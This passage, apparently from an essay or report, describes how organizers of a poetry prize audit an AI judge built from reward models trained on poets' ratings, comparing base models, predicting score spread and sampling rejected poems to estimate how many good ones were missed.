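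Repeating the audit with another base model shows which findings are specific to the first. As in the experiments with Llama and Gemma, the organizers train reward models from both base models on the same poets' ratings, several times each. If models with different bases disagree much more than repeated runs from the same base, the base is affecting the verdicts, and the two sets of models can't both be tracking the poets' average. Agreement would rule out much less, since the two sets could share a bias.

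Last, the organizers report disagreement as well as averages. A poem that divides the poets might win a prize if it reached the panel, even with a middling average. The organizers therefore have the judge predict the spread of poets' scores, and they check those predictions on the 80 test poems. They also reserve 50 of the 300 places for poems likely to divide readers. Poems on which the two halves of the public disagree also best distinguish the first two hypotheses. The organizers pick these poems using half of the readers and test the judge against the other half, so that they don't mistake noise for disagreement.

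They also have the panel read 100 of the 2,700 rejected poems, chosen at random. If the panel would have shortlisted five, the judge probably rejected about 135 poems that the panel would have kept.
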